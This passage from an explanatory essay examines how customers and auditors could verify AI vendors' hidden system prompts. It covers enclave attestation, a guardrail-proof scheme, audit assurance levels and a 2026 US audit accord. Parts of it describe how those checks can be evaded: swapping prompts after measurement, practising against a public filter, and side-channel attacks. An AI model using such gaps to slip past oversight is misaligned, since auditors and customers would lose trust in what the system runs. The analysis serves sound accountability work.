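Attestation narrows this gap. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the measurement with the one they expect.

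Attestation could cover a meta prompt if it were combined with a commitment. The program in the enclave would load the template and the salt, compute their hash and include it in the signed statement. A customer would compare that hash with the one the auditor had examined. If they matched, the customer would know, without seeing the template, that the server had loaded the text the auditor read. Somebody also has to check that the program puts the template into the model's input, so the vendor must either publish the program or let the auditor inspect it.

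Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype that does this for models. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted tests. Neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the tests, produces one overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the tests. The statement goes into a public log. When people later use the model, also in an enclave, each answer comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and its score. The protocol does not treat a meta prompt as a separate item, but a developer could presumably add its hash to the others.

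The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through Llama-3.1-8B, compressed so that it would fit into an Amazon enclave. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. It gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on another benchmark, against 2.6%. So the audits gave usable results, but very slowly. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second and the graphics processor 202, which means that an answer of 300 tokens would take nearly three minutes instead of a second and a half. At $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, it was also about 48 times as expensive. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7, which matches an ordinary processor without the enclave.)

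Most of that penalty came from doing without a graphics processor, since the same kind of CPU produced only 2.04 tokens a second even without an enclave. Some newer graphics processors have a protected mode, and Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold with them. In 2025, the protected mode still couldn't run large commercial models, because they need several graphics processors working together and it didn't support that.

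Attestation also shifts trust to the hardware maker. Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways, including through side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing. If the cloud provider and the vendor are the same company, as with Microsoft, a customer who distrusts the vendor gains less from attestation. Microsoft could use another firm's chips for the signatures, but its own staff would still run the data center.

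### Proof that a filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for content filters that comes closer to everyday use. It addresses the risk that a developer might advertise a safety filter and then not run it. A public filter runs in an enclave, inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the developer's agent. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the measurement of the wrapper and a hash of the question and answer. The user can check the statement in about five milliseconds.

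The researchers tried to cheat by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed statement, or the answer itself. The check caught all 210 attempts. Running in the enclave increased response times by 25% to 38%, which a chatbot's users would probably tolerate. The rented server cost 18.5 times as much as a typical server that could run the agent without an enclave, although the difference was only between 19 cents and one cent an hour.

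The guarantee covers only the filter. Jin and colleagues treat the agent's system prompt as the developer's private property, so it enters the enclave after the measurement and no signature covers it. A developer could replace the prompt between two answers and every check would still pass. Verifying a meta prompt would require changing the design so that the hardware measures the template too.

Even for the filter, the proof is limited. Llama Guard 3, the filter in the experiment, caught only 54% of the unsafe material, and a user would still receive a valid certificate for the 46% it missed. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practise evading it, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. In their demonstration, both the filter's model and the agent's model ran on outside services, so the wrapper could prove where it had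 sent the text but not what happened there. The filter's service was OpenRouter, the gateway on which Wang and colleagues found providers adding hidden prompts.

Microsoft couldn't adopt Jin and colleagues' scheme as it stands without publishing its filters. An auditor could perhaps examine a secret filter, measure its error rates and publish its hash for customers to check. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, whereas users of the original scheme can read the code themselves.

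### Prompts that the software assembles anew

The text of a finished meta prompt usually varies. The vendor's software may fill in the date, the user's language, the available tools and the customer organisation's instructions, and may use a different template for each model. The hash of the complete input therefore differs with every request, and there is no published value to compare it with.

The vendor can commit to the template and the assembly program instead, as long as the auditor looks closely at the blanks. A blank for the date is harmless if the program accepts only dates. A blank for "additional guidance", filled from a database that staff can edit, could hold an order to avoid a political subject without changing the attested template. An auditor relying on a commitment to the main template alone could have missed both the change to other code that brought back Grok's outdated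 instructions and Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which could involve modifying the prompt only for certain requests.

A strict design would let the program fill the blanks only with short values of a fixed type or with text from sources on a measured list. It would also place search results and emails where the model has learned to give them low priority. For each answer, the enclave could sign a hash of the whole assembled input. The hash would be meaningless to anyone without the input, but if the customer later disputed an answer, the vendor could show the input to an auditor, who could confirm that it matched the hash.

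This would take away much of what vendors like about meta prompts. A company that now fixes a fault within hours by adding a sentence would have to publish a new hash each time, and perhaps wait for an auditor to approve the change. For urgent edits, it could publish the hash first and have the auditor review the change within a few days. If another company runs the model, attestation can prove only what the enclave sent, unless that company also attests to its own servers. Copilot uses models from several developers, so a complete chain of attestation would need cooperation that no customer can arrange.

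With all of this in place, a customer would know which instructions the model received, but would still need the ablation to learn whether the model followed them.

### Where outside auditing stands

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) comes from AVERI, a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage had just founded (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). It has several dozen co-authors from universities, research institutes and audit organisations, though not all endorse every claim. It centres on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

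| Level | Duration | Access to the system | Rough cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal data, and removal of any safeguard | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
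| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and can catch only glaring problems. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and can detect carelessness or cherry-picked test results, but they still assume nobody is deliberately deceiving them. At AAL-3, they should find most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must expect determined cheating, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers (those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

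For a meta prompt, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An auditor who can only switch the classifiers on and off can test two of the four conditions, both layers together and the meta prompt alone. Microsoft's customers can already do roughly this with the switch for harmful content. An AAL-2 auditor can remove any safeguard, and so can also test the classifiers alone and the system with neither layer. AAL-2 auditors also check that the system they examined is the one the company has deployed.

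Brundage and colleagues list system prompts among the information a company may share with auditors, and among the settings that can make an audit misleading if they are changed, even when the model stays the same. But their proposal covers companies that develop frontier AI, not those that only deploy other companies' models. Microsoft is hard to classify. It trains its own models, and the definition of a developer includes a company that adds significant abilities such as tool use to an existing model, which may well be what Microsoft did with Copilot Cowork. The proposal plainly doesn't cover a firm that adds a meta prompt to a rented model and sells the result as a school tutor.

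The US government has obtained a promise of outside audits, but with far less detail. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

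The first deadlines were announced on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor has inspected anything.

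The quality of the auditors is also an open question. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but Brundage and colleagues had already raised the same problem in January. They proposed a nonprofit body to accredit and discipline auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002.

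These auditors probably won't read any product's meta prompt. The reported terms cover the capabilities and alignment of frontier models, and specifically mention cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A meta prompt can be one of the controls on a deployed model, so an auditor at OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably ask for those of ChatGPT or Claude. But the reported terms don't require the company to hand them over, and an auditor checking whether a model helps people make weapons has little reason to study what an assistant leaves out of a housing file.

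Copilot's meta prompt is even further from being audited. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft did not sign the accord, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. The accord may lead to audits of the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Copilot uses. Those audits would help somewhat, since Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too.

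Customers would have to ask for an inspection of the meta prompt itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing, with the strictest ones for high-stakes uses. A single school can't pay for a million-dollar audit, but reading a few pages and running 8,000 requests should cost far less than examining a whole company. SLM and SURF, which already negotiate with Microsoft for the Dutch state and its universities, could share the cost and put the four-condition test into the next contract.
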